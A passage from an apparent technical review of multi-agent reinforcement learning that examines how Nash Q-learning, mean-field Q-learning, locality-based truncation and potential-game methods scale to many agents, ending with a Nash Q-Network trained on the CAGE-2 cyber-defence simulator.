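The deep-learning experiments provide little evidence about how much experience a network saves. In Ding and colleagues' smaller random game, NASH_DQN's exploitability had levelled off by 10,000 episodes, but by then a table would also have had plenty of data, with about 370 visits for each of its 81 entries. For the video games, the published learning curves show the exploiters, which trained after NASH_DQN had finished.

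There is even less evidence of how much experience the other deep methods save. NashNetwork's fixed batch of data was also large enough for a tabular method, Gautam and colleagues reported training loss instead of exploitability, and Casgrain and colleagues didn't measure the data efficiency they claimed.

The clearest sign of a saving is the grid test by Prasad and colleagues, which used no neural network. When they described each state only by the distances between the agents, a description they chose by hand, their method converged in about five seconds. At the speed of the original run, that is roughly 100,000 steps, or 200 times fewer than with the full state.

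A direct test would be to train minimax-Q with a table and with a neural network on the same game, and plot exploitability against the number of steps. Littman's soccer game would suit this test because it is small enough for a table and Guan and colleagues have already computed exact best responses in it.

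## How can one agent learn among many similar agents?

If a Q-network has one output per joint action, its output layer still grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba, 2026), one base station picks one of four power levels for each of its users, and its Q-network has an output for every combination. That makes 64 outputs for three users, 1,024 for five and about a million for ten. The last hidden layer has 128 units, so the output layer for ten users would need about 135 million weights. Training lasts 50,000 steps, in which the base station could try fewer than 5% of those combinations. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) makes the more general point that a neural network can reduce storage, but exploring the joint actions can still take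 a lot of data as the number of agents grows.

With five users, the Q-network did no better than choosing powers at random (3.66 bits per channel use against 3.71), while a constant 2 watts per user reached 5.12. Four times as much training raised the Q-network to only 3.94. Iradukunda and colleagues blame the large output layer, but at five users bootstrapping probably did more harm than the 1,024 outputs. A network that also had one output per combination of powers, but predicted only the immediate reward, reached 6.69. The simulation draws new channel conditions at every step whatever the base station does, so the chosen powers don't affect later rewards and bootstrapping only adds noise.

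The simplest way to shrink the output layer is to give each user its own four-output network that ignores what the others do. In a five-user version of the problem with interference, these independent learners reached 1.37 bits, about the same as constant power (1.38), while the joint-action network that predicts immediate rewards reached 2.02. The comparison is a little unfair because each independent learner saw only its own channel. Iradukunda and colleagues give no throughput for any learned method with ten users, where small networks would matter most.

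### Replacing the others with their average

Mean-field Q-learning is a compromise between tracking every other agent's action and ignoring them all. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start by splitting agent $i$'s Q-function into pairwise terms, one for each of its $m$ neighbours:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} q_i(s,a_i,a_k).$$

The function $q_i$ is the same for every neighbour. In the power game from the start, agent 1's payoff for low power was 6 against a low-power neighbour and 1 against a high-power neighbour, and its payoffs for high power were 8 and 3. If a transmitter has four neighbours and one uses high power, its average payoff is $(6+6+6+1)/4 = 4.75$ for low power and $(8+8+8+3)/4 = 6.75$ for high power. Only the number of high-power neighbours matters, so five cases, from zero to four, replace 16.

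The next step replaces the neighbours' actions with their average. Write each action as a list of zeros with a single one at the chosen action. The average $\bar a$ of these lists gives the fraction of neighbours using each action, here 0.75 for low and 0.25 for high. Let $\delta_k = a_k - \bar a$ be neighbour $k$'s difference from the average. A Taylor expansion around $\bar a$ gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_k q_i(s,a_i,a_k) = q_i(s,a_i,\bar a) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_k \delta_k^\top\,\nabla^2 q_i(s,a_i,\tilde a_k)\,\delta_k,$$

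where $\tilde a_k$ lies somewhere between $a_k$ and $\bar a$. The first-order terms vanish because differences from an average add up to zero. If the slope of $q_i$ changes at a rate of at most $M$, each term in the last sum lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, so the total error is at most $M$.

This bound doesn't shrink as neighbours are added. Yang and colleagues argue that the errors of similar neighbours tend to cancel, but if $q_i$ curves the same way everywhere, the errors all have the same sign. The error is avoidable when actions are chosen from a list, because only the values at the pure actions matter, and a flat surface, which has $M = 0$, can always join them. The strong assumption is therefore the pairwise split, and a neural network relaxes even that because it can learn a curved function of $\bar a$. For example, suppose a packet gets through only if no neighbour sends. A second sender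 does no extra damage, so the result isn't a sum of pairwise effects, but it depends only on whether the fraction of senders is zero.

### How much the average saves

If 20 agents have four actions each, the 19 agents other than the learner can act in $4^{19}$ ways, or about $2.7 \times 10^{11}$. If we only count how many of them chose each action, there are 1,540 possible histograms. A network can take the four counts as extra inputs and have four outputs, one for each of the learner's own actions.

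Averaging the actions doesn't shrink the state, but if the nodes are interchangeable, a histogram can summarize their statuses too. In the ten-node network with three queue levels and four powers, each node is in one of 12 combinations of queue and power. Agent $i$ only needs to track its own combination and a histogram of the other nine, which reduces the table from 62 billion entries to about two million. All ten agents can also share one table. With twenty nodes, the table has about 660 million entries, which is large but no longer unreasonable. These counts assume that every node affects every other node in the same way, which isn't true of a network with a few links per node.

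### The update without a solver

The agent picks its actions with a softmax policy, which favours actions with higher values:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s,\bar a) \propto e^{\beta q_i(s,a_i,\bar a)}.$$

In the example with four neighbours and $\beta = 1$, the transmitter picks high power 88% of the time. If the example describes the next state, that state's value is $0.12 \times 4.75 + 0.88 \times 6.75 \approx 6.51$. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the update target is about 6.86. Tabular Nash Q-learning would have to solve a five-player game to compute the target.

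The average action depends on every agent's policy, and those policies depend on the average. Yang and colleagues therefore compute the policies from the previous average, draw new actions, average them, and repeat. This works if agents don't react too sharply to the average. Suppose a large group of devices chooses between two channels, and a device's payoff is the fraction of the group on the other channel. If 90% start on channel A and $\beta = 1$, then 31% choose A in the next round, then 59%, then 45%, and the shares settle at one half. With the sharper reactions of $\beta = 10$, almost nobody chooses A in the next round, almost everybody does in the one after, and the group keeps switching. In this game the shares settle only if $\beta$ is below 2.

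Yang and colleagues prove that the method converges to the Nash Q-values, but the proof relies on Hu and Wellman's condition on the stage games. It also has two requirements that seem to conflict, because $\beta$ must grow without limit for the policies to become greedy, but the average is guaranteed to converge only if $\beta$ is small enough. The theorem also has no term for the error from averaging, so it can hold exactly only where that error is zero.

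### Tests with hundreds of agents

The neural version, MF-Q, was an advance in 2018, when most work on deep multi-agent learning stopped at a few dozen agents. In the first test, 100, 500 or 1,000 agents each picked a whole number from 0 to 9 and all earned

$$G(x) = x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2},$$

where $x$ is the sum of their choices. All the methods did well with 100 agents. With 500 and 1,000, only MF-Q and its actor-critic relative MF-AC learned a good allocation, while independent Q-learning and three other baselines failed.

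The tests with more agents also make it much harder to find any reward at all. By the formula, 100 agents choosing at random already earn about 98% of the maximum, because their sum averages 450 and the best sum is about 445. With 500 agents, the random sum averages 2,250 and the reward is practically zero. So it isn't clear how much of MF-Q's advantage comes from knowing the average action.

The second test used the Ising model, a model of magnetism from physics, with 400 agents on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent chooses up or down and earns more when it agrees with its four neighbours. MF-Q closely matched a standard simulation, including the temperature (about 1.2) at which order breaks down. The Ising model is the best case for the method because the reward really is a sum of identical pairwise terms.

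In the third test, two armies of 64 agents fought on a grid. After 2,000 rounds of self-play, MF-Q beat independent Q-learning, and the methods ranked the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256. But independent Q-learning easily beat MF-AC, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the mean field. Yang and colleagues compared the armies only with one another, so, as in the fighting games, the results don't show how exploitable they are.

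### When the neighbours differ

The average $\bar a$ doesn't show which neighbour did what. If one of four neighbours uses high power, its distance matters a great deal, but $\bar a$ is the same whether that neighbour is nearby or at the edge of range. Carmona and Laurière describe this as the basic trade-off between mean-field models, which need agents that are alike or exchangeable, and methods built on a sparse graph, which can keep each agent's identity.

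A partial remedy is to sort the agents into types and keep one average per type. Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues did this in 2020 and extended the method to agents with only partial observations a year later. Using types increases the number of cases to distinguish, but not prohibitively. If the 19 other agents consist of nine of one type and ten of another, there are 62,920 possible pairs of histograms, compared with 1,540 histograms for a single type.

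Factorised Q-learning goes further and keeps a separate pairwise term for each neighbour, but in compressed form:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \approx b_i(s,a_i) + \sum_{k \ne i} u_i(s,a_i)^\top w_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $b_i$ is the value of the agent's own action, and $u_i$ and $w_k$ are short lists of numbers that a network learns. With 20 agents, four actions and lists of length eight, the whole system needs 1,360 outputs, while a joint-action network would need about $10^{12}$ for each agent. A strong interferer can now have a larger $w_k$ than a distant one. However, the effects of different neighbours add up, so in the example where any single sender ruins the packet, two senders would wrongly count as twice as bad as one, a mistake that MF-Q can avoid.

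### Games between very large groups

Some systems consist of a few large groups, such as the thousands of devices that each of two operators runs on the same radio band. A mean-field-type game models each group as a coalition of infinitely many identical members, with a central player that sets the rule its members follow. The rule determines a member's action probabilities from its own status and the distribution of statuses in every coalition. Members cooperate within their coalition, which competes with the others. At a Nash equilibrium, no central player can gain by changing its rule, although a single device might still gain by deviating from the rule.

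The state of the game is now a set of distributions. A coalition of 1,000 devices, each in one of three statuses, has about $10^{477}$ arrangements but only 501,501 histograms. As the number of devices goes to infinity, two fractions describe the coalition completely.

Real coalitions are finite, so the equilibrium of the infinite game is only approximately right for them. A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* bounds what any coalition could gain by switching to another rule:

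$$\varepsilon = C\,\max_i \frac{|S_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{N_i}},$$

where coalition $i$ has $N_i$ members, each with $|S_i|$ statuses and $|A_i|$ actions, and $C$ is a constant. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many members. The square root comes from chance: when $N_i$ members act at random, the fraction in each status typically misses its expected value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_i}$.

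Such an error can grow from step to step because members respond to the distributions. It grows by a factor of at most $1 + L_\pi + L_p$ per step, where $L_\pi$ and $L_p$ bound how strongly the rules and the transitions respond. Discounting multiplies the error's effect by $\gamma$ at each step, and the theorem requires this to outweigh the growth, so that $\gamma(1 + L_\pi + L_p) < 1$. This is a severe restriction when $\gamma = 0.99$. If a tenth of a rival coalition moved elsewhere, members could shift their action probabilities by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which leaves little strategic interaction between coalitions.

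### Nash Q-learning on distributions

To use a table, the program rounds each distribution and each rule to the nearest point on a grid. The central players are then ordinary agents in a finite stochastic game, and Nash Q-learning runs as usual.

The amount of computation no longer depends on the number of members, but it now grows with the number of statuses. With fractions in steps of a tenth, a coalition has 66 possible distributions over three locations and 131 million over 25. The stage games grow even faster, because an "action" is a whole rule. If members at each of three locations choose among three moves, with probabilities in tenths, there are $66^3 = 287{,}496$ rules per coalition. A stage game between two coalitions then has about 83 billion cells, so only a much coarser grid is practical.

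Convergence to the rounded game's equilibrium again depends on Hu and Wellman's condition. Another theorem shows that the error from rounding is proportional to the grid spacing, but it assumes that a single pure policy gives every coalition its best possible outcome at every state. This assumption rules out any real conflict between coalitions, including the mild conflict in the algorithm's test game, where one coalition tries to match the other's distribution and the other would rather not be matched.

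The deep version drops the grid and the solver. It adapts DDPG, the algorithm for continuous actions that Casgrain and colleagues used as a benchmark. For each coalition, one network takes all the distributions as input and outputs move probabilities for every location. A second network estimates the value of the coalition's own rule, without taking the other coalitions' rules as input. Leaving those rules out keeps the networks small but also removes the equilibrium step. Each coalition therefore learns against rivals whose rules keep changing, and there is no proof that the coalitions settle on an equilibrium.

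The tests measured exploitability by training a best response for each coalition. The scales differ from game to game, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Game | Method | Exploitability | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two coalitions on 3 locations, one matching the other | Nash Q-learning on a grid | 471 | 2,355 |
| Two coalitions spreading out over four rooms | Deep version | 2.16 | 3.13 |
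| Four coalitions, each chasing the next | Deep version | 38.8 | 131.4 |
| Two coalitions moving to target positions | Deep version | 1.39 | 2.69 |

The four-room game has the largest input, 200 numbers, and the smallest improvement, 31%. Training took up to seven days on one graphics processor. In the first game the baseline was independent Q-learning, and in the others it was the same deep method with the other coalitions hidden. The last three rows therefore show that it helps to see where the other coalitions are, but not that the method finds equilibria better than another method would. As with NASH_DQN, the figures are only lower bounds on exploitability.

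All four simulations moved the distributions directly, as if the coalitions were infinitely large, so they don't measure the extra error in a finite system. For coalitions of 1,000 devices, the factor $1/\sqrt{N_i}$ is about 0.03. If the ten-node network split into two coalitions of five, it would be about 0.45.

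## How can agents use the fact that each affects mainly its neighbours?

Mean-field averaging discards information about which neighbour took which action. In a sparse network, a node may instead be able to keep a detailed table for its own surroundings and ignore everything further away, because distant nodes affect it only through the nodes in between. Most methods built on this idea have all the agents maximize one shared reward, so they aren't designed to find a Nash equilibrium. Only a few results cover agents with separate interests.

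### Why influence fades with distance

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, made the idea precise. The $\kappa$-hop neighbourhood of node $i$ contains the node itself and every node within $\kappa$ links of it. The exponential decay property holds if changing the states and actions of all the nodes outside this neighbourhood changes node $i$'s Q-value by at most

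$$c\,\rho^{\kappa+1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\rho$ is below 1.

In their model, a node's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its immediate neighbours. Each node chooses actions by looking only at its own state, which is called a localized policy. A change three links away therefore needs three steps to reach node $i$. If two situations differ only outside the $\kappa$-hop neighbourhood, node $i$ expects the same rewards up to step $\kappa$. Only later rewards can differ, and discounting limits their total. If no reward exceeds $\bar r$, the difference is at most

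$$\sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

So the property always holds with $\rho = \gamma$ and $c = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) gives the same rate for policies that also use the immediate neighbours' states. The argument would fail if a node reacted directly to a distant part of the network.

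The decay is faster when a node's past soon stops affecting its state. Suppose that, under any policies and from any starting point, the distribution of each node's state and action approaches its long-run distribution at a rate of $\mu^t$. Then $\rho$ falls to $\gamma\mu$. A lightly loaded queue empties often, so its earlier length soon stops mattering, but in a congested queue the effect can last a long time. The decay is therefore probably slowest in the networks where good control matters most.

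A truncated Q-function stores one value for each combination of states and actions inside the neighbourhood. This value is a weighted average of the full Q-values that match the combination. These full Q-values differ from one another by at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$, so the average differs from each of them by at most the same amount, whatever the weights.

### A ring of 20 nodes

Suppose 20 agents form a ring, each with three statuses and four actions. A full table has $12^{20}$ entries per agent, far too many to store. With $\kappa = 1$, each agent's table covers only that agent and its two neighbours, so it has $12^3 = 1{,}728$ entries.

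The table below gives the error for rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the total reward can reach 10. One error column uses only discounting, with $\rho = 0.9$ and $c = 10$. The other assumes fast mixing with $\mu = 0.5$, which gives $\rho = 0.45$ and $c \approx 3.6$.

| $\kappa$ | Nodes covered | Entries per agent | Entries for all 20 agents | Error bound, $\rho = 0.9$ | Error bound, $\rho = 0.45$ |
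| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 240 | 9.0 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,728 | 34,560 | 8.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 5 | 248,832 | 5.0 million | 7.3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 36 million | 717 million | 6.6 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 9 | 5.2 billion | 103 billion | 5.9 | 0.07 |

Each extra hop makes the tables 144 times larger and multiplies the error bound by $\rho$. With fast mixing, $\kappa = 2$ is a reasonable compromise. With discounting alone, the bound guarantees almost nothing for any table a computer could store. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 43 hops, but 10 hops already cover the whole ring.

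The shape of the network matters as much as its size. On a large square grid, a two-hop neighbourhood has 13 nodes instead of five, so each table needs about $10^{14}$ entries. If every node is linked to every other, even $\kappa = 1$ covers the whole network, so truncation does not make the tables any smaller.

A neural network could replace the truncated table. Its inputs would be the neighbourhood's states and actions, and their number grows only linearly with the number of nodes covered.

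### Learning with truncated tables

The algorithm by Qu and colleagues, Scalable Actor-Critic, alternates between two stages. While all policies stay fixed, each agent updates its truncated table:

$$\hat Q_i(s_N,a_N) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat Q_i(s_N,a_N) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma\,\hat Q_i(s'_N,a'_N)\,\big].$$

Here $N$ is the $\kappa$-hop neighbourhood, and $a'_N$ contains the actions its nodes take next. The table estimates the value of the current policies because the update has no maximum or Nash operator. Each agent then adjusts its policy to increase the sum of the Q-values of all nodes in its neighbourhood. Agents exchange information within $\kappa$ hops during training and don't need to communicate afterwards.

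With enough training, the policies approach a stationary point of the shared reward, where small changes to the policies barely affect the reward. This point may be only a local optimum. The remaining error, measured by the squared gradient, is proportional to $\rho^{\kappa+1}$. The experience needed grows roughly with the size of the largest truncated table, so on the ring it depends on $12^{2\kappa+1}$ instead of $12^{20}$.

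The constants in this theorem are very large. For the ring with $\rho = 0.45$, the bound on the squared gradient becomes tighter than the trivial limit from bounded rewards only when $\kappa$ reaches 7, and each table would then have about $10^{16}$ entries. The theorem shows how the error scales but can't be used to choose $\kappa$ in practice.

The experimental results were much better than the bound. In one test, eight nodes form a line, each with a state of 0 or 1. Only node 1 earns a reward, which is 1 whenever its state is 1. Its state is 1 if node 2's state was 1 a step earlier. Nodes 2 to 7 reach state 1 only by choosing action 1, which always works if the next node's state is 1 and works 80% of the time otherwise. Node 8's state becomes whichever action it chose. The best policy is for every node to always choose action 1, and with $\gamma = 0.7$ it gives an average discounted reward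 of about 0.42 per node.

A node more than $\kappa$ links from node 1 gets no learning signal, because every Q-value in its neighbourhood is zero. This matters little for distant nodes, because their actions hardly affect node 1. The gap to the best reward shrank exponentially as $\kappa$ rose to 4. Beyond that, any gain was only about 0.001, small enough for noise to hide, and the larger tables were harder to train. In a simulated wireless network, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 helped, but raising it to 2 added little.

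### How policies affect the decay

Discounting guarantees some decay, but many network operators care about long-run averages, such as packets delivered per second. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) shows that a large class of these problems has exponential decay, even though the general problem is intractable. The result requires the nodes' influence on one another to stay below a limit, even under the worst-case choice of actions.

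Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, relax this condition by taking account of the policies the agents actually use. They bound how much a change in one agent's state can shift the probabilities of another's next state, and put these bounds in a matrix:

$$H = E^s + E^a\,\Pi(\pi).$$

The first term, $E^s$, is the direct effect of states on next states. The second term is the effect through actions. In it, $\Pi(\pi)$ measures how strongly the agents' action probabilities react to a change in state, and $E^a$ measures how strongly actions affect next states.

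Suppose agent 2's next state always copies agent 1's action. If a change in agent 1's state shifts agent 1's action probabilities by only 5 percentage points, it also shifts the probabilities of agent 2's next state by only 5 points. A worst-case analysis would instead treat the two agents as linked as closely as possible.

Multiplying $H$ by itself $t$ times adds up the influence along all paths of $t$ steps. Influence therefore fades exponentially if the spectral radius of $H$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Earlier work required every row of a similar matrix to add up to less than 1, which is stricter. For example, take

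$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row sums to 1.2, so the older test fails, but both eigenvalues are 0.6. Chakraborty and colleagues put the truncation error at ten hops below 0.01, which seems to ignore a constant. If each agent's reward varies by up to 1, summing the remaining terms gives a bound of about 0.12 at ten hops, and the bound takes 16 hops to fall below 0.01. The influence still fades, but more slowly at first than would be expected from the eigenvalue.

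With discounting, the decay rate becomes $\gamma$ times the spectral radius. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a spectral radius of 0.5, Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that about seven hops are enough for an error of 0.01, compared with 458 from discounting alone. These figures also leave out constants, but the difference is large enough that including them would not eliminate it.

An algorithm can make influence between agents fade faster with distance by making each agent's policy less sensitive to other agents' states. Raising the temperature $\tau$ of a softmax policy does this by making the choice of action more random. If changing one agent's state changes a second agent's action scores by at most $L$, it changes the second agent's action probabilities by at most $L/(2\tau)$.

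Guaranteeing decay this way can require making an agent's choices almost random. Suppose one hub's action determines the next states of 20 other nodes, and each of those states can change the hub's scores by up to 1. The method then guarantees decay only for temperatures above 10. At that temperature, a hub choosing between two actions whose scores differ by 1 would pick the better one only 52.5% of the time. In other systems, smoother policies don't help. For example, if two agents' states copy each other, the spectral radius is 1 whatever the agents do.

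Agents seeking an equilibrium have even less freedom to smooth their policies, because a smoother policy may no longer be a best response. The framework assumes a shared reward, and its method for improving policies uses quantities that agents can't generally compute from local information. Chakraborty and colleagues ran no simulations.

### Leaving out irrelevant variables

Even a small neighbourhood can contain a lot of information that doesn't matter. *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSAC, which learns how variables affect one another and drops the irrelevant ones. For each agent, it starts with the variables that directly affect the agent's reward. It then adds the variables that affect those one step later, and repeats this $\kappa$ times, moving outwards through the neighbourhood.

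For example, suppose each node on the ring reports its queue, temperature and battery level, each with three possible values. A node then has 27 statuses, and a truncated table with $\kappa = 2$ needs $108^5$ entries, or about 15 billion. If only the queues affect rewards, directly or indirectly, GSAC needs the original 248,832 entries. When the causal structure is correct, the error is at most $2\bar r\gamma^{\kappa+1}/(1-\gamma)$, twice the bound for ordinary truncation.

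GSAC is also designed to adapt to new environments. It trains the agents in several versions of the system, each described by a few numbers called domain factors, such as one for how busy the traffic is. The policy takes these factors as input, so in a new environment the agents estimate them from a few short runs and use the matching policy. On two benchmarks, GSAC adapted quickly and did significantly better than learning from scratch.

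The method assumes that the causal links are the same in every environment and only the domain factors change. It could therefore adapt to heavier traffic on existing links, but the theory doesn't cover a new link between two nodes. GSAC, too, maximizes a shared reward.

### One agent connected to all the others

Truncation doesn't help in a network with a central hub, because any two nodes are at most two links apart. But if the other nodes are alike, the hub may need to observe only a few of them. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) studied one global agent and $n$ identical local agents. At each step, the global agent sees the states of only $k$ local agents. Each local agent sees its own state and the global agent's.

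Their algorithm alternates between training the global agent and training the local agents. With the local agents' shared policy fixed, the global agent learns Q-values for a smaller system with only $k$ local agents. When it uses the resulting policy in the full system, it draws a random sample of $k$ local agents. The global policy then stays fixed while the local agents learn a better shared policy. Each change raises the common reward, apart from learning errors, and the process ends at an approximate Nash equilibrium whose error is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

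Suppose a base station serves 1,000 devices, each in one of three statuses. A sample of 25 devices has 351 possible histograms, compared with 501,501 for all 1,000. The sample estimates the fraction of devices in a given status with a standard error of at most 0.1. A sample of 100 halves that bound but has 5,151 possible histograms.

If $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, the number of samples needed grows only as a power of $\log n$, but the equilibrium error falls very slowly. Increasing $n$ from a thousand devices to a million doubles $\log n$, which reduces the error by only about 29%.

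The result is a Nash equilibrium, but of a game with a shared reward. Neither the global policy nor the local one can be improved on its own, although changing both might help. For example, suppose everyone earns 1 if the base station and the devices all use channel A, 2 if they all use channel B, and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for all of them to use A, because neither side gains by switching alone.

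### Why a shared reward makes the problem easier

The line of eight nodes shows how much a shared reward changes the problem. Nodes 2 to 8 learn to choose action 1 only because the algorithm trains them to increase node 1's reward. If each node maximized only its own reward, every joint policy would be a Nash equilibrium, because nodes 2 to 8 would earn nothing whatever they did and node 1's action has no effect on its own state. These equilibria would include one in which node 1 never earns anything after the start.

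The decay property also applies to fixed, localized policies, whereas Nash Q-learning computes new equilibrium strategies from the state of the whole network. These strategies depend on one another, so a change at one node can immediately affect distant nodes. Suppose 20 nodes are in a row, and node 1 does best to send if its queue is full and wait if it is empty. Every other node earns 2 for doing the opposite of the node on its left, plus 1 for sending. Each of these nodes then does best to do the opposite of its left neighbour, so when node 1's queue changes from full to empty, the equilibrium action of all 20 nodes changes.

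In the only equilibrium, nodes alternate between sending and waiting along the row. If node 1 sends, node 20 waits and earns 2. If node 1 waits, node 20 sends and earns 3. Node 1's queue therefore changes node 20's equilibrium payoff by 1, even though they are 19 links apart, and the effect would be just as large in a longer row with an even number of nodes. A truncated table for node 20 can't represent this effect. Restricting the nodes to localized policies removes the problem, but it also rules out this equilibrium, because node 20 can't observe node 1's queue.

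### Self-interested agents in potential games

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games*, proved a result for self-interested agents with localized policies. An ordinary Markov potential game has one potential function for all agents. In the networked version, each agent $i$ has its own potential function, $\Phi_i$. When any agent $j$ within $\kappa_G$ hops of $i$ changes its policy, $j$'s expected return $J_j$ must change by exactly as much as $\Phi_i$. This condition need not hold for agents farther away.

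Each agent estimates the value of its own actions from the states in its neighbourhood, averaging over what the other agents do, and then adjusts its policy to increase its own return. Leaving out the neighbours' actions makes the tables much smaller. On the ring, each agent needs $3^3 \times 4 = 108$ entries for $\kappa = 1$ and 972 for $\kappa = 2$, and linear features can replace even these tables. As with other per-agent Q-values, old data become misleading, so the agents collect new data in every round.

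The guarantee bounds the average amount each agent could have gained during training by switching to its best localized policy. For a target error of $\varepsilon$, the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Further errors remain from ignoring distant nodes, using linear features and exploring randomly.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as the first such bound for competitive games that doesn't depend on the number of agents. Each agent's computation is local, but the guarantee still gets much worse as the network grows, because at least one other quantity in the bound must grow too. That quantity, $D$, is 1 divided by the smallest probability of visiting any state of the whole network, and the bound is proportional to it. The ring has $3^{20}$ states, or about 3.5 billion, so $D$ is at least that large. The number of training rounds in the bound grows with $D^4$, which is more than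 $10^{38}$. The exploration error also contains the number of agents explicitly.

The proof also assumes that agents never come close to abandoning their best actions during training, but noisy updates could violate this assumption. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a penalty that keeps policies random.

One test of the method had 12 drivers travel from four starting points to the same destination. At each step, a driver either waits, for a penalty of 0.5, or takes a road, for a penalty of 0.5 plus the number of drivers on it. The drivers used information from one hop away. Over 4,000 rounds, the gain from switching to a newly trained best response fell to about zero, averaged over ten random starting policies. The drivers affect one another's penalties but not one another's positions, so the game is an ordinary Markov potential game. The test therefore doesn't cover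 the wider class of games, or networks in which one node's transmissions lengthen another's queue.

### Equilibria of sparse stage games

For games without a potential, a sparse network can at least make the stage game's payoff tables smaller. In a graphical game, which Michael Kearns, Michael Littman and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions. If the stage game on the ring had this form, each node would need $4^3 = 64$ payoffs instead of about a trillion.

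Kearns, Littman and Singh also gave an algorithm that finds approximate equilibria in polynomial time when the graph is a tree and each player has few neighbours. In a row of nodes, the algorithm starts at one end. For each pair of strategies that a node and the next one might use, it records whether the nodes so far can all be playing best replies. With four actions and probabilities in tenths, a node has 286 possible strategies, so each record covers 81,796 pairs. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the row.

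This speed depends on the tree structure. In sparse networks with loops, Rubinstein's 2015 hardness result still applies.

The stage games in Nash Q-learning also include future rewards, which can depend on distant nodes. Truncating the Q-values to leave out distant nodes would turn the stage games into graphical games, but the row of 20 nodes shows that a node's effect on equilibrium values doesn't always fade with distance. Even where it does, a small truncation error could change which equilibrium the solver selects. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether localized algorithms with guarantees exist for games without a potential.

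## What have tests on simulated networks shown?

Computer security is a natural test for Nash Q-learning because an attacker and a defender have opposed aims and each has to anticipate the other. Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025) trained a deep version of the algorithm on a simulated company network in *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*. Their game has only two players, so it doesn't show how the algorithm performs with more agents. A 2025 study of devices that share a server tested up to 50 agents, but those agents don't look for a Nash equilibrium.

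### The network and its attacker

Xie and colleagues used CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition for automated defenders that runs in a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version of the challenge. The network is divided into user machines, the servers that support them, and an operational group whose main server keeps a factory running. The attacker starts with control of one user machine, which the defender can't take back. To capture another machine, the attacker has to find it, scan its services, exploit one of them and then gain full control (root access). With root access on the operational server, the attacker can disrupt the factory with an action called Impact.

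At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can analyse a machine for signs of intrusion, set up a decoy service, remove an intruder that doesn't yet have root access, or restore a machine to a clean state. Its reward for the step is

$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - v - c - 10\,I,$$

where the attacker has root access on $h$ ordinary machines and $v$ servers, $c$ is 1 if the defender used Restore, and $I$ is 1 if an Impact succeeded. A perfect defence scores zero.

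*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) puts the number of states in CAGE-2 at around $10^{39}$, which is too many to store in a table.

### How the Nash Q-Network learns

The Nash Q-Network has a critic and two policy networks. The critic takes both players' observations, $s_B$ for the defender and $s_R$ for the attacker, and outputs a matrix with one value for each pair of actions. Xie and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum, so one matrix is enough, as in NASH_DQN. Each policy network takes only its own player's observation and outputs a probability for each action. Training repeats three steps:

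1. The players use their policy networks to play many games in parallel.
2. The critic moves its predictions towards the target
$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a_B,\,a_R} \pi_B(a_B \mid s'_B)\,\pi_R(a_R \mid s'_R)\,Q(s'_B,s'_R,a_B,a_R).$$
3. For each sampled pair of observations, the program computes equilibrium strategies $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_R$ of the critic's matrix. Each policy network then moves towards its player's equilibrium strategy by reducing the cross-entropy $-\sum_a \sigma_i(a)\log\pi_i(a \mid s_i)$.

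The second step departs from Nash Q-learning. Its target contains the next stage game's average value under the players' current policies instead of its equilibrium value. Xie and colleagues chose this target because equilibrium targets can be very volatile early in training. In the zero-sum game between the monitor and the intruder, for example, the equilibrium value is 4/3, but if both players currently pick each channel half the time, the target uses 1.5. The critic therefore learns the value of the current policies, and Hu and Wellman's convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

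This design also reduces the solver's work. NASH_DQN solves a game for every target, while the Nash Q-Network solves games only to train the policies. Training runs for 1,000 epochs of 64 games, with up to 2,000 steps per game, so solving once per step would require at most 128 million solutions, compared with 1.9 billion in the NASH_DQN estimate. Each game it solves is much larger, though, with 145 defender actions in the original scenario. After training, the policy networks choose the defender's actions without a solver.

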